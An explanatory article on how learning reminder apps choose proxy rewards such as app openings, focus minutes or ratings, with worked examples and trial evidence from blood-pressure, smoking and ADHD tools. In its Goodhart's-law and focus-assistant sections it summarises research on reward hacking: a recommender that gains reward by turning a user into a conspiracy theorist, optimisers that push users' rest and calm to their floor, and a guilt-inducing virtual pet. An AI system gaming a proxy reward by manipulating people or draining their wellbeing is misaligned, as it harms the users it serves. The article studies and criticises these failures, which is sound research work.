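# Reminders that learn: when engagement, later focus or ratings stand in for user wellbeing

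## How software learns when to send a reminder

Phone apps remind people to stand up, take a pill, walk after lunch or finish a language lesson. The simplest follow a timetable. Others use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software tries different actions, gets a number after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. This number is called the reward, and the designers have to decide what it measures. Health researchers use the method in just-in-time adaptive interventions, which are programmes that offer help with smoking, diet, exercise or low mood and adjust it to a person's circumstances through the day. Companies use much the same method for notifications that bring customers back to a product.

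Most such reminders are what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call nudges: changes to how a choice is presented that shift behaviour predictably without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. They are also persuasive technology, B. J. Fogg's term for interactive technology designed to change attitudes or behaviour without force or deceit. Both definitions imply that someone has chosen the direction of the change, which raises the question of whose goal it is. The designer of a learning reminder chooses only the reward, and the software learns the timing and wording from data. Phones can't measure wellbeing directly, so the designer has to use another measure as the reward.

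### One cycle of a learning reminder

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app for adults with high blood pressure who need to eat less salt. A decision point occurs when the phone's location data show that a participant has arrived at a grocery shop or restaurant. The phone then collects the time of day, the day of the week, the weather, the participant's current activity, and whether the participant has opened the app in the past week. A policy uses this information to set the probability of sending a notification, and the software chooses at random, with that probability, whether to send one. The team capped the probability at 95%, so there is always some chance that no notification is sent.

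The software then records a reward of 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes, and 0 otherwise. Two months and four months after each participant joins, it refits a statistical model to the accumulated records and replaces the policy. The team expected only two to four decision points per person per week, so more frequent updates would have increased computing costs while adding little new data each time.

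*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard notation for such a loop. At decision time *t* the software observes a state *S*, takes an action *A* and receives a reward *R*. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state.

### Two reminders and silence

Most digital health trials that adapt as they run use an algorithm called a contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to spend some coins to find out which pays best. The "context" is the user's situation.

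In a made-up example, an app reminds office workers to get up from their desks. It can send a plain message, send a message suggesting a short walk, or send nothing. The reward is 1 if the phone detects movement within fifteen minutes. The software starts with no data on mid-afternoons, so it tries each option ten times, which is called exploration. The walk message does best, with 5 successes out of 10.

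Choosing the option that has done best so far is called exploitation. If the software only exploited, it would send the walk message forever. A common compromise is to take the leading option 90% of the time and pick at random among all three the other 10%. Over the next 300 mid-afternoon decisions, the software would then choose the walk message about 280 times and each of the other two options about 10 times.

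| Option | First 30 decisions | Next 300 decisions | Estimate after all 330 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.50 |
| Walk message | 5 of 10 | 126 of 280 | 0.45 |
| Silence | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.20 |

The plain message had an unlucky start but now leads, so the policy switches to it. Twenty tries is little evidence, and the switch may be a mistake, so the policy keeps exploring. Gonzalez and colleagues used a subtler method, Thompson sampling, which is the most common in these trials. The software keeps a range of plausible values for each option, draws one value from each range and picks the option with the highest draw, so it tries uncertain options more often than ones it has already measured well.

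Sending nothing has to be one of the options. Otherwise the plain message would appear to work 50% of the time, even though two workers in ten would have got up anyway. Exploration also means that some people get messages that look worse on the data so far. That hardly matters when software is learning a video game, but Gazi and colleagues point out that it can burden people or drive them to delete the app.

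### What the next reward leaves out

Just before lunch, the same workers mostly get up on their own. Suppose the estimates then are 0.80 for silence, 0.82 for the plain message and 0.75 for the walk message. The bandit sends the plain message because it has the highest estimate.

Suppose that every message carries a 2% chance that the recipient turns notifications off for good. Each afternoon message adds 0.3 of a break (0.50 against 0.20), and a user receives 50 of them on average before switching off, so future afternoon messages add 15 breaks in total. The lunchtime message adds 0.02 of a break but carries a 2% chance of losing those 15 breaks, an expected loss of 0.3, which is fifteen times the gain. The bandit's calculation leaves out this loss because it falls on later afternoons.

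Full reinforcement learning also counts rewards from the later afternoons. It maximises the total *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, as in a bandit, while at 0.9 the software in effect plans about ten decisions ahead. With good enough data, it would learn not to send reminders before lunch.

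Bandit algorithms also assume that people's responses to reminders don't change over time. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, note that this assumption typically fails in programmes meant to change behaviour. People also get used to messages, so the fortieth identical one has less effect than the first.

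Trials keep using bandits mostly because data are scarce. In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) observe that learning methods in robotics need thousands of interactions, while a health app gets tens to hundreds per person. With so little data, a short planning horizon is biased but gives steadier results. As a simple compromise, Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that future trials subtract a fixed penalty from the algorithm's reward for each message. In the office example, any penalty between 0.02 and 0.3 would stop the lunchtime message and keep the afternoon one. Nofshin and colleagues go further and build the long-term aim into the reward, with a bonus when the person reaches the goal (a healed shoulder after physiotherapy, for example) and penalties for dropout and for each intervention.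 They tested the design only on simulated people.

### Near and distant outcomes

The healed shoulder is a distal outcome, the long-term result the reminders are for, while doing the exercises this evening is a proximal outcome. In *Missing data in microrandomized trials*, Zhang, Dziak and colleagues (2025) define both terms using a study of people giving up smoking. The distal outcome was seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12. The proximal outcome was whether the person had used any self-control strategy, such as a short mindfulness exercise, in the past hour.

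That study was a micro-randomised trial, the standard experiment in this field. An ordinary trial randomises each person once, but this app randomised each participant up to six times a day for ten days, skipping moments when the participant was driving or had switched on privacy mode. Each time, it assigned one of three options: no prompt, a prompt for an easy strategy, or a prompt for a more demanding one. An hour later, the app asked what the participant had done. The main analysis covered 99 people over eight days, or 4,752 decision points, and compared the hours after a prompt with the hours after no prompt. Because prompts were assigned at random, a difference between those hours is an effect of the prompt and not of, say, prompts arriving at calmer moments.

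The design is good at measuring what a reminder does in the next hour, but the designers assume that this effect helps people stop smoking by week 12. In the review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) finds the same gap across digital health, where the reward is often a short-term behavioural stand-in and whether increasing it improves lasting health "remains a separate question."

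Statisticians have begun to work on this gap. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) proposes choosing the policy directly by its estimated effect on the distal outcome. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, keep the surrogate but use it only to help choose when to measure the real outcome, which alone defines success. In their bandit, the software receives the surrogate after every action and then decides whether to measure the real outcome, which it can do at most *B* times in *T* rounds. Their upper bound on total losses scales with 1 + √(*T*/*B*), so it rises fairly slowly as measurements become rarer. Compared with measuring every round, the bound is one and a half times as large when a quarter of rounds are measured and five and a half times as large when one in a hundred is. But the method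 needs a real outcome for each round, which rules out outcomes such as blood pressure after six months that can't be attributed to any one reminder.

### Three kinds of reward

App use is the easiest thing to reward because the phone records it automatically and almost never misses it. LowSalt4Life 2 counts whether the person opens the app within 30 minutes. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, the protocol for a trial of three styles of reminder, counts whether the person logs a meal within two hours. But these measures only capture engagement. A shopper who opens the app scores 1 even if they then buy crisps, and a shopper who picks the low-salt soup without touching the phone scores 0.

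A reward based on later behaviour comes closer to the goal. In *RoME* (2023), a paper on bandit methods for mobile health, the reward for a notification is the cube root of the next day's step count, so a day of 8,000 steps counts twice as much as a day of 1,000, rather than eight times as much. One proposed assistant for adults with ADHD would use later focus in a similar way. This kind of reward tracks something a person might care about, but it is noisy, because work shifts and rain affect step counts far more than a message does. It also ignores any harm the behaviour caused, so steps taken on a sprained ankle count in full.

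The remaining option is to ask users for ratings. *Personalizing digital mental health*, a 60-day trial, sent participants one of six types of therapeutic text message, or none, each day and asked them three hours later to rate their mood from 1 to 9. A rating can reflect things that sensors miss, such as whether a well-timed message was annoying. But it covers only the moment of asking and only the people who answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the likely bias: if stressed people both ignore the advice and skip the survey, the remaining answers make the advice look better than it is. Each request for a rating also interrupts the user, which is partly why the LowSalt4Life 2 team rejected self-reports.

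Researchers usually measure wellbeing differently from all of these, mostly by asking people to judge their lives or recall their feelings over a longer period. The Satisfaction With Life Scale has five statements about life as a whole, each rated from 1 to 7. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 index asks how much of the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. Other approaches put more weight on how well people function than on how they feel. Self-determination theory, which Švihrová and colleagues recommend to app designers, holds that people keep up a behaviour better when it supports their sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. These measures can disagree, since a person can be miserable in the middle of a worthwhile project. Answers about the past two weeks also can't show much about the effect of a single reminder.

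### Goodhart's law and three ways a proxy fails

All of these rewards are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the thing that matters. The economist Charles Goodhart gave the classic warning about proxies in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original version, that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes." The popular version, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The same paper retells the story of colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed more rats with tails.

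Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. For reminders a rougher division does more work, because the remedies differ.

Sometimes the proxy is only weakly related to the goal from the start. If the office app counted taps on the message instead of movement, it would learn to send messages that people tap, but taps are a poor measure of whether anyone stood up. Neither a better algorithm nor more data would fix this. The designers can catch the problem before any learning starts by checking whether, in ordinary use, people are more likely to stand up when they tap the message.

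In other cases, a proxy correlates with the true goal under ordinary behaviour, but optimising the proxy makes results on the true goal worse than before. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking this way. In one of the paper's simulations, software controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers and is rewarded for average speed. In normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. After the software was trained on speed alone, that correlation broke down and commutes were worse than under the ordinary driving policy. Checking the correlation before training would have wrongly suggested that speed was a safe reward. The paper proposes penalising the policy for straying far from ordinary behaviour, where the correlation holds.

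How badly a measure fails as a stand-in for the goal depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the true goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, the link between measure and goal fades among the top scores, but extremely slowly. If huge discrepancies are common enough, the link turns negative, and the highest scores belong to worse cases. Minutes of app use might well have such discrepancies, since the longest sessions could come from people who can't put the phone down.

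The hardest failure to detect is when the system changes the person who produces the signal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a stylised example. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so the first one gives the recommender a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later video gives +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, converting him yields the highest total reward. A system that counts only the next reward would leave Bob alone, so the long horizon that fixes the lunchtime problem creates this one. Shortening the horizon isn't a safe fix either, because the paper shows that short horizons can create other incentives to influence people.

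Short-sighted learners can also come to shift their users' interests because of how engineers tune them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) simulated content recommenders under population-based training, in which several copies learn side by side and those with higher scores replace those with lower scores. These recommenders shifted their users' interests earlier, faster and further than recommenders trained without this method. A company that tries several notification algorithms for a few months and keeps the one with the best retention is arguably doing something similar.

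Reminders can change people in undramatic ways. Suppose the office workers come to rely on the buzz, and the share who get up unprompted in mid-afternoon falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The message still works half the time, so its measured advantage over silence grows from 0.30 to 0.45. The data are now stronger evidence for sending it, even though the workers have become worse at taking breaks on their own.

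## A proposed focus assistant for adults with ADHD

Adults with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often find it hard to start a task, return to it after an interruption, or notice how much time has passed. In *Toward Neurodivergent-Aware Productivity*, Deshmukh (2025) argues that task boards and rigid timers often overwhelm them, and proposes an assistant that would decide when to intervene based on how people use their computers.

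The assistant would run on the user's own laptop and send no data elsewhere. It would record how often the user switches tabs or applications and how long the computer sits idle, and use this to estimate whether the person is drifting, tired or in "hyperfocus", an absorption so deep that they lose track of time. It would then gently suggest aloud, for example, going back to an unfinished document or taking a break. It could also offer a playlist or a breathing exercise.

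Deshmukh proposes using reinforcement learning to adjust the timing, frequency and content of these suggestions. The reward could be better focus after a break, or the user's rating of how useful the suggestion was. The passage gives no formula for either.

Nobody has trained such a policy. The assistant is a concept in early prototyping that uses rules instead of learned models and has no data from real use. It draws on a survey of 25 professionals with ADHD and the experience of a software developer who has the condition. Most respondents said "maybe" to the idea, depending on how it worked. One disliked being told what to do, even when the advice was right, and wanted a tool that would check up on a goal they had announced themselves.

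The safeguards are better developed than the learning. Users could pause the assistant, mute it at certain hours, set how often it speaks and delete everything it has stored. It would keep no record of their performance and award no points. By contrast, *Tether* (Shah, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for software engineers with ADHD that gives points and badges for staying focused, but has not yet been tested with its intended users. Deshmukh's caution looks sensible given the findings of *r/ADHD* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5,379 posts from an online ADHD community. Members described guilt and self-blame over lost time and abandoned tools, and many tools required the self-regulation they were meant to support.

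Reinforcement learning would make these safeguards harder to maintain, though. A bandit has to keep a running score for each reminder, which is a performance ledger even if the user never sees it. Deshmukh writes that deleting the stored data wouldn't affect how the assistant works. That is plausible if the assistant follows fixed rules, but one that learns would have to either start again or keep what it had learned from the deleted data.

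Focus is also hard to measure. Deshmukh suggests thresholds such as the number of open windows or the rate of switching, with self-reports as an alternative. Those thresholds would mark a programmer as distracted for comparing six documents but not for watching a film in full screen. In *Understanding Personal Productivity*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2019) similarly criticize trackers that count time in work applications. The 24 knowledge workers in their two-week diary study considered a much wider range of activities productive.

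### Three rewards and three different reminders

Suppose the measurement worked perfectly. Dana, a made-up programmer, starts switching between tabs at three in the afternoon. The assistant can suggest going straight back to her report, offer a playlist, suggest a ten-minute walk, or stay silent. The figures below are invented averages over many such afternoons. Work, rest and calm (low stress) are scores out of 10 for the whole day, and the last column is their sum.

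| Option | Focused minutes in next hour | Rating (1 to 5) | Work | Rest | Calm | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the report | 44 | 3.0 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Playlist | 36 | 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Ten-minute walk | 38 | 3.9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Silence | 35 | none | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

If the reward is focused minutes, the software learns to send Dana back to the report. She has a good hour but is exhausted by five, so she gets no more done over the day than she would have without a reminder, and she ends it more tired and stressed. If the reward is her rating, the software learns to offer the playlist, which she enjoys, but she gets less work done. It learns to suggest the walk only if the reward is the whole-day score. This result doesn't depend on the equal weights, because no other option beats the walk on work, rest or calm.

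The focus reward does worst because it selects the only reminder that leaves Dana worse off than no reminder. It would also fail during hyperfocus. Someone who has worked for four hours without lunch is already scoring close to 60 focused minutes an hour, so any break would lower the score, and the software would learn not to suggest one.

A designer might still prefer the focus reward because it produces a number after every reminder. The whole-day score produces only one number a day, and Dana has to fill in a questionnaire to get it. If her scores vary by about 5 points from day to day for unrelated reasons, a conventional trial would need about 44 walk days and 44 silent days to reliably detect the difference between 17 and 14.

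### Focus that would have come back anyway

Like the office app, the assistant has to withhold some reminders to find out what they add. It sends them when focus is low, and an unusually bad hour tends to be followed by a better one even without a reminder, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose Dana manages 20 focused minutes in the hour before the prompt to go back to the report and 44 in the hour after, but would have recovered to 35 without it. The prompt then added only 9 of the 24 minutes she gained. The playlist added only 1 minute of an apparent 16-minute gain.

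This error adds the same 15 minutes to every reminder's estimated benefit, so it doesn't change which reminder ranks best, but it does affect whether to send one at all. Suppose the designers subtract 5 focused minutes for each interruption. Without silence as a comparison, the playlist looks well worth sending because it appears to add 16 minutes, even though it really adds only 1, less than the 5 subtracted.

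Trying silence fixes the estimate but not the choice of reward. The walk gives Dana her best day, but it adds only 3 focused minutes over silence, so the same penalty would rule it out too. Software can learn to game ratings, and users also can't rate a suggestion they never received, so the designers would have to score silence themselves. That score would largely determine how often the assistant interrupts.

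### What happens when the reward omits rest

The example has only a few options, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study software that can keep increasing an incomplete reward indefinitely. In their model, a person cares about *L* things, such as work, rest and calm, and the reward counts only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). More of any of them makes the person better off, but they all use the same limited resources, such as the hours and energy in a day. Each also can't fall below a minimum. The software raises the reward step by step until the reward can go no higher.

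Their first theorem is that if this process settles, everything the reward omits ends up at its floor. The proof is that if rest were still above its floor, the software could raise the reward by taking a little away and using the freed time for slightly more work, so the process couldn't have settled.

A floor may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. It assumes that for any chosen level of wellbeing, however low, the set of possible situations at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that going too far in any direction becomes either impossible or worse than the chosen level. The reward then has a highest value within the set. If the floor for rest is low enough, the software can exceed that value by draining rest further, which takes the person out of the set. Full optimisation therefore leaves them at or below the chosen level. This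 holds for every incomplete reward of the kind in the model, whichever things the designers count.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a content recommender that has four attributes whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Dana's scores can follow the same rule. Her silent day has 5 for work, 4 for rest and 5 for calm, a total of 14. Suppose the reward counts work alone. The squares of her scores add up to only 66, so work can rise to 7.7 without lowering rest or calm, and the total climbs to 16.7. Raising work further means lowering rest or calm. With both at 1, work reaches 9.9 and the total falls to 11.9. Raising work by the last 0.1, to 10, takes both rest and calm from 1 to zero. Because the total rose along with the reward at first, a short trial could easily have approved the reward.

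A reminder on a laptop has much less power than the model assumes. Choosing among three messages can't drive anybody's rest to zero, and Dana can ignore the messages or switch them off. The theorem also requires a low enough floor, and hunger or a partner coming home may end the working day well before rest falls that far. The theorem fits better where the software can invent new messages, send them at any time and keep optimising for months.

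*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a step towards a goal can lead to very bad policies, including when no item is missing. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward but then keeps the software in an ordinary state for a long time, so a policy that maximises average reward stays at the intermediate step. Focus is also an intermediate step. If Dana finishes the report at four, the focused minutes stop, but another hour of polishing would add more.

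Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to hold the omitted things constant, so that any gain in the reward is a real gain. Dana's work score would then stop at 7.7, and her rest and calm scores wouldn't change. This is hard in general because designers would have to protect things they haven't listed, but an assistant could at least have a fixed rule against prompts that delay lunch or run into the evening. The other is to keep changing the reward so that it always counts whatever would help the person most at that moment. For Dana, this is first rest, her lowest score, and later whatever has fallen behind. This is guaranteed to help only if the software doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted things and changes them slowly enough for people to react. In Deshmukh's survey, 59% of respondents wanted weekly summaries, which would be a natural time to ask what the reward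 should count next.

### What focus tools have done in practice

The closest field evidence comes from simpler tools. HabitLab is a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. Its interventions include showing a timer, hiding the news feed and closing the tab after a minute. HabitLab includes a bandit algorithm that looks for the intervention that minimises each user's time on a site. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2018) switched this algorithm off in *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition* to test whether variety itself helps.

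In the first experiment, 217 new HabitLab users alternated between blocks of days with one fixed intervention and blocks with a random intervention at each visit (rotation). Rotation cut the estimated time on a site from 146 to 96 seconds a day, or 34%. The fixed intervention seemed to wear off quickly, with time on the site rising by about 25% for each further day of exposure, though that estimate rests on only 124 daily records. But rotation also led more people to quit. After seven days, 39% were still using HabitLab under rotation, compared with 68% under the fixed intervention. Some of the 34% reduction may therefore not be real, because the people who quit may have been those the interventions helped least.

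A bandit rewarded for low time on site would also fail to account for dropout, unless its reward included a penalty like the one Nofshin and colleagues use. Rewarding retention instead would favor interventions that keep users but do little to reduce their time on site. The Facebook interventions that kept the most users only displayed the time spent, and they were among the least effective. The researchers had faced the same trade-off when they chose HabitLab's default interventions for their low dropout in pilots, because the experiment needed users.

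Explaining the rotation helped retain users. In a later experiment with 93 people, a short note with each new intervention kept 79% of users for a week, against 44% without it, and the team found no loss of effectiveness. Adding a button to turn the new intervention off made little further difference, keeping 80%. More control doesn't always protect users, because they may use it to make things easier for themselves. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) found in the logs of more than 8,000 HabitLab users that they tend to choose easier interventions over time.

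People who spend less time on Facebook might just spend more time on something else, which a reward based on one site would not measure. Kovacs, Gregory and colleagues (2019), in *Conservation of Procrastination*, tested this with 1,790 browser users and 782 users of an Android version. Each week, they randomly assigned each chosen site or app to show an intervention on every visit or on only a fifth of visits. Frequent interventions cut time on the chosen browser sites by 8%. The paper reports a 37% cut on Android, but the coefficient in its regression corresponds to about 4%, so the size of that effect is unclear.

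The saved time didn't move to other websites. When interventions appeared on every visit rather than never, users spent about 16% less time on sites they hadn't chosen for interventions, perhaps because Facebook and Reddit are full of links to them. On Android, time in other apps didn't change significantly. The researchers also found no shift between phone and computer, but only 82 people supplied data from both. The margin of error for the effect of phone interventions on browser time runs from roughly a third less to 60% more, so a large shift of procrastination to the computer is still possible. The study didn't cover tablets or television.

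Jang, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Like Adding a Small Weight to a Scale About to Tip*, did run a bandit. Their app paid 72 people in South Korea up to 100 won (about 8 US cents) for each hour in which they used their phones for less than ten minutes. Thompson sampling chose the amount for one group, and the other groups got fixed or random payments. Success rates rose by about 19 percentage points across the groups. The bandit did no better than the alternatives but cost about half as much, and lowering costs was one of its objectives. One participant with fixed payments planned to split their usual 15-minute lesson on Duolingo, the language-learning app, across two hours, so both hours could count as successes even though the lesson took just as long. Another said they would keep using the phone for reading or navigation whatever the payment, and the measure would count those hours as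 failures.

Getting the timing right seems easier. Orzikulova, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Time2Stop*, built a phone app that predicts good moments to interrupt overuse, explains its choice and adjusts to users' feedback. In an eight-week experiment with 71 people, the adaptive versions were at least 32.8% more accurate than the baseline methods in relative terms, and users were over 8% more receptive. Visits to the apps fell by 7.0% to 8.9%. This is good evidence that feedback can improve timing, the part of Deshmukh's proposal most likely to work, but visit counts don't measure what people did with the time or how they felt at the end of the day.

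Without such learning, prompts often arrive at bad moments. In *FocusBuddy*, Ouf and Hussein (2026) gave 20 students a water-bottle case with a small screen showing a virtual pet. Fixed timers made the pet hungry 30 minutes after the student's last drink and bored after an hour without movement. Over two weeks, the median student reported getting up four times a day instead of two, and the longest stretch of sitting fell from 162.5 to 90 minutes. These changes are weak evidence because the study had no control group and the students estimated their earlier habits only at the end.

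The complaints are more informative. Eight of the 20 objected to prompts that interrupted their focus, such as during a presentation or while they were solving a hard problem. One student ignored two prompts while stuck on a problem, then got up at the third, which came just after they solved it. A learning system could pick up that pattern if its sensors could tell when a task had ended. Skipping a prompt also made the pet look sad, and one student took breaks "mostly because I felt bad rather than because I wanted one." If movement were the reward, those breaks would count as successes, and the software would learn to keep using the sad pet.

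## Blood-pressure apps and the reward of opening the app

Nobody has yet measured what the focus assistant's reminders would do. In a single trial, University of Michigan researchers measured how reminders affected both app use and behaviour in people with high blood pressure, and the two results differed sharply.

The myBPmyLife trial enrolled 602 adults who reported having high blood pressure. Everyone got a blood-pressure monitor and a smartwatch. About half also got an app for setting goals and finding lower-sodium foods, which sent them notifications.

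Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, analysed a micro-randomised trial of these notifications. Four times a day for about six months, the app randomly sent a message about physical activity (12.5% chance), a message about diet (12.5%) or nothing (75%). The wording depended partly on the time of day, the weather and the person's confidence about low-sodium eating. The odds stayed the same whatever the person did, so the app wasn't learning. The analysis covered 287 people and 187,517 decision points.

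The activity messages had almost no effect on walking. Steps in the next hour were 1.01 times as high after a message as after none, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.04. People took 456 steps in an average hour, so even the top of that range is about 18 extra steps. People who were less active at the start took about 4% more steps after a message, but this was one of several exploratory comparisons. The diet messages did no better. In the 24 hours after one, people recorded 0.93 times as many lower-sodium food choices as without one (0.83 to 1.04).

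App use did rise, however, by 95.5% in the hour after a diet message, and searches for low-sodium foods rose by 113%. The researchers decided to examine app use only after the fact, so these results are exploratory, but the interval for the increase in app use runs from 81% to 110%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A better reason for caution is that the diet messages encouraged people to look up foods in the app, so opening it was close to following the instruction.

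The food result has a different weakness, because it counts only the choices that people recorded in the app. But the messages brought people into the app, where they could record a choice, so if anything they should have raised the count. A large hidden effect on eating therefore seems unlikely.

Over six months, people given the app and notifications took 489 more steps a day (22 to 956) than the control group and consumed 285 mg less sodium (108 to 462), about 9% of their starting intake. But their systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood-pressure numbers, did not fall relative to the control group. Participants had only mildly raised pressure and were already fairly active, which may have left little room for improvement. Even a perfect record of what they ate would therefore have been a proxy that could improve without the drop in blood pressure the app was meant to produce.

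### What a bandit would learn from the trial

Suppose a bandit using Thompson sampling were given all these records and had to choose, four times a day, between sending one kind of message and sending nothing. It would send the message with a probability equal to the chance, given the data, that the message does better than sending nothing. The table shows that probability, calculated from the trial's estimates. The calculation assumes no prior information and no penalty for sending messages, and it caps the probability at 95%, as in LowSalt4Life 2.

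| Message | Reward | Ratio in the trial | Chance of sending | Messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | App use within an hour | 1.96 | 95% (the cap) | 3.8 |
| Diet | Lower-sodium choices within 24 hours | 0.93 | about 11% | 0.5 |
| Activity | Steps within an hour | 1.01 | about 80% | 3.2 |

The bandit rewarded for app use would send about 660 diet messages over the 173-day intervention, while the one rewarded for food choices would send about 80, even though both would have learned from the same people receiving the same messages.

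The bandit rewarded for app use would also keep sending messages as their effect shrank, because with no penalty for sending, any positive effect favors sending. In the trial, the messages' effect on app use was largest at the start and then shrank, but it was still clearly positive at the end. The effect would probably fade faster at nearly four diet messages a day than at the trial's rate of one every two days.

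Penalizing each message would make the software send fewer, but it would still send them when they are most likely to get people to open the app, which may not be when they would improve what people eat.

Systems that reward the behaviour itself, as some walking trials do, still need a penalty for interruptions. In the last row of the table, the bandit sends three activity messages a day for about five extra steps each, because a ratio of 1.01 is probably better than sending nothing and its reward includes no such penalty.

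The food-choice reward has practical problems too. Each 24-hour window contains several decision points, so the software can't easily attribute a choice to one message. Golbus and colleagues left 22.6% of decision points out of this analysis to keep diet messages from overlapping, and a bandit that sent them often would have few windows without overlap. The bandit would also learn from what people record, so it might learn when they are willing to log food, which is another form of engagement.

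### Why LowSalt4Life 2 rewards app openings

Several of the same researchers worked on LowSalt4Life 2, the trial whose bandit gets a reward when the user opens the app within 30 minutes of reaching a shop or restaurant. Dorsch, Cornellier and colleagues (2020) tested an earlier version of the app, which had no bandit, in *Effects of a Novel Contextual Just-In-Time Mobile App Intervention (LowSalt4Life)*. They gave it to 24 people with high blood pressure for eight weeks, while 26 others got the usual dietary advice.

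This pilot's results were mixed. Daily sodium, estimated from a morning urine sample, fell by 462 mg with the app and rose by 381 mg without it. When measured more directly, with full 24-hour urine collections, it fell by 637 mg with the app and 322 mg without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Systolic pressure fell by 7.5 points with the app and 0.7 without it, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. The data on food searches covered the whole group, not individuals, so the pilot couldn't show whether people who used the app more ate less salt.

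In the second trial, the researchers wanted the bandit to encourage low-sodium choices, but Gonzalez and colleagues explain that they couldn't reward those choices directly. Self-reports would have been a burden, left many gaps and might not have matched what people did. Laboratory measures of sodium weren't feasible after each visit to a shop, and no phone sensor detects which food somebody chose. App openings, which the phone records anyway, were somewhat related to the goal because people can use the app to search a restaurant's menu or find a less salty version of a product. The 30-minute window leaves time for such a search while excluding many unrelated openings.

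For these reasons, the reward was practical to collect. Whether it leads to good reminders depends on how closely app openings track food choices, and Gonzalez and colleagues expected this link to weaken during the trial.

### When people no longer need the app

Early on, choosing low-sodium food is new to most participants, so opening the app is a reasonable sign that they are trying. By the last month, participants the programme has helped may choose well from memory and have no reason to look anything up. A notification could still help them keep up the habit, but the algorithm gets no reward if they don't open the app, so it may send too few. Gonzalez and colleagues accepted this risk because people get tired of notifications anyway.

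Suppose a participant named Ruth opens the app on 20% of visits without a notification and 35% with one in her first month, so the bandit learns to send them. By the fifth month, she knows which bread and soup to buy and opens the app on 2% of visits either way. With enough of these later records, the bandit would estimate that notifications make no difference to whether she opens the app, and would send one on about half of her visits. A penalty per message would push that share towards zero.

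That may be a fine result for Ruth, who has little need of reminders. But suppose Sam, another participant, lost interest in his diet in the third month and now, like Ruth, opens the app on 2% of visits. The software considers whether a person has opened the app in the past week, but usually neither has. It would treat them alike, although Sam needs more help, or a different kind.

The real data from myBPmyLife are ambiguous in the same way. Golbus and colleagues suggest that the effect on app use may have shrunk because people had absorbed the advice or because they had stopped responding to the messages. *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps* (James, Krein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 71% of app users stop within roughly 90 days. Trial participants are probably more committed than typical app users, but over six months there could easily be more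 people like Sam than like Ruth.

Ruth's success could also affect other people's reminders. The software last updates her policy after four months, so nothing she does in the fifth month changes her own notifications. But the model pools records across participants and can estimate separate effects for the period after day 112, so people who enrol later could get fewer notifications in their last two months partly because earlier participants had learned to manage without the app.

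### Opening the app as a first step

One defence of this reward is that an app can't help people who never open it. Golbus and colleagues consider a version of this argument, in which the notifications brought people into the app, where its goals and feedback may have produced the improvements at six months. They cite earlier research that links greater use of digital health programmes to better health. They also suggest that the notifications themselves may have helped in ways the trial's short-term measures missed, for example by gradually teaching people which foods are salty.

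The earlier research is weak support, because motivated people are likely to use health apps more and also look after themselves better. Random assignment in myBPmyLife avoids this problem for the short-term effects of the notifications. But no group had the app without notifications, so the app alone could have produced the whole six-month improvement. "Necessary" is also too strong, since people can read a message on the lock screen and act on it without opening the app.

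The notifications can't have added many openings either. Someone who took part for the full 173 days got about 86 diet messages. If they would have opened the app anyway within an hour of 5% of those messages, a 95.5% increase adds about 4 openings in six months. At 20% it adds about 17. The most it could add is about 42, at which point the person would be opening the app after every message. These figures leave out openings more than an hour after a message and any that the activity messages prompted.

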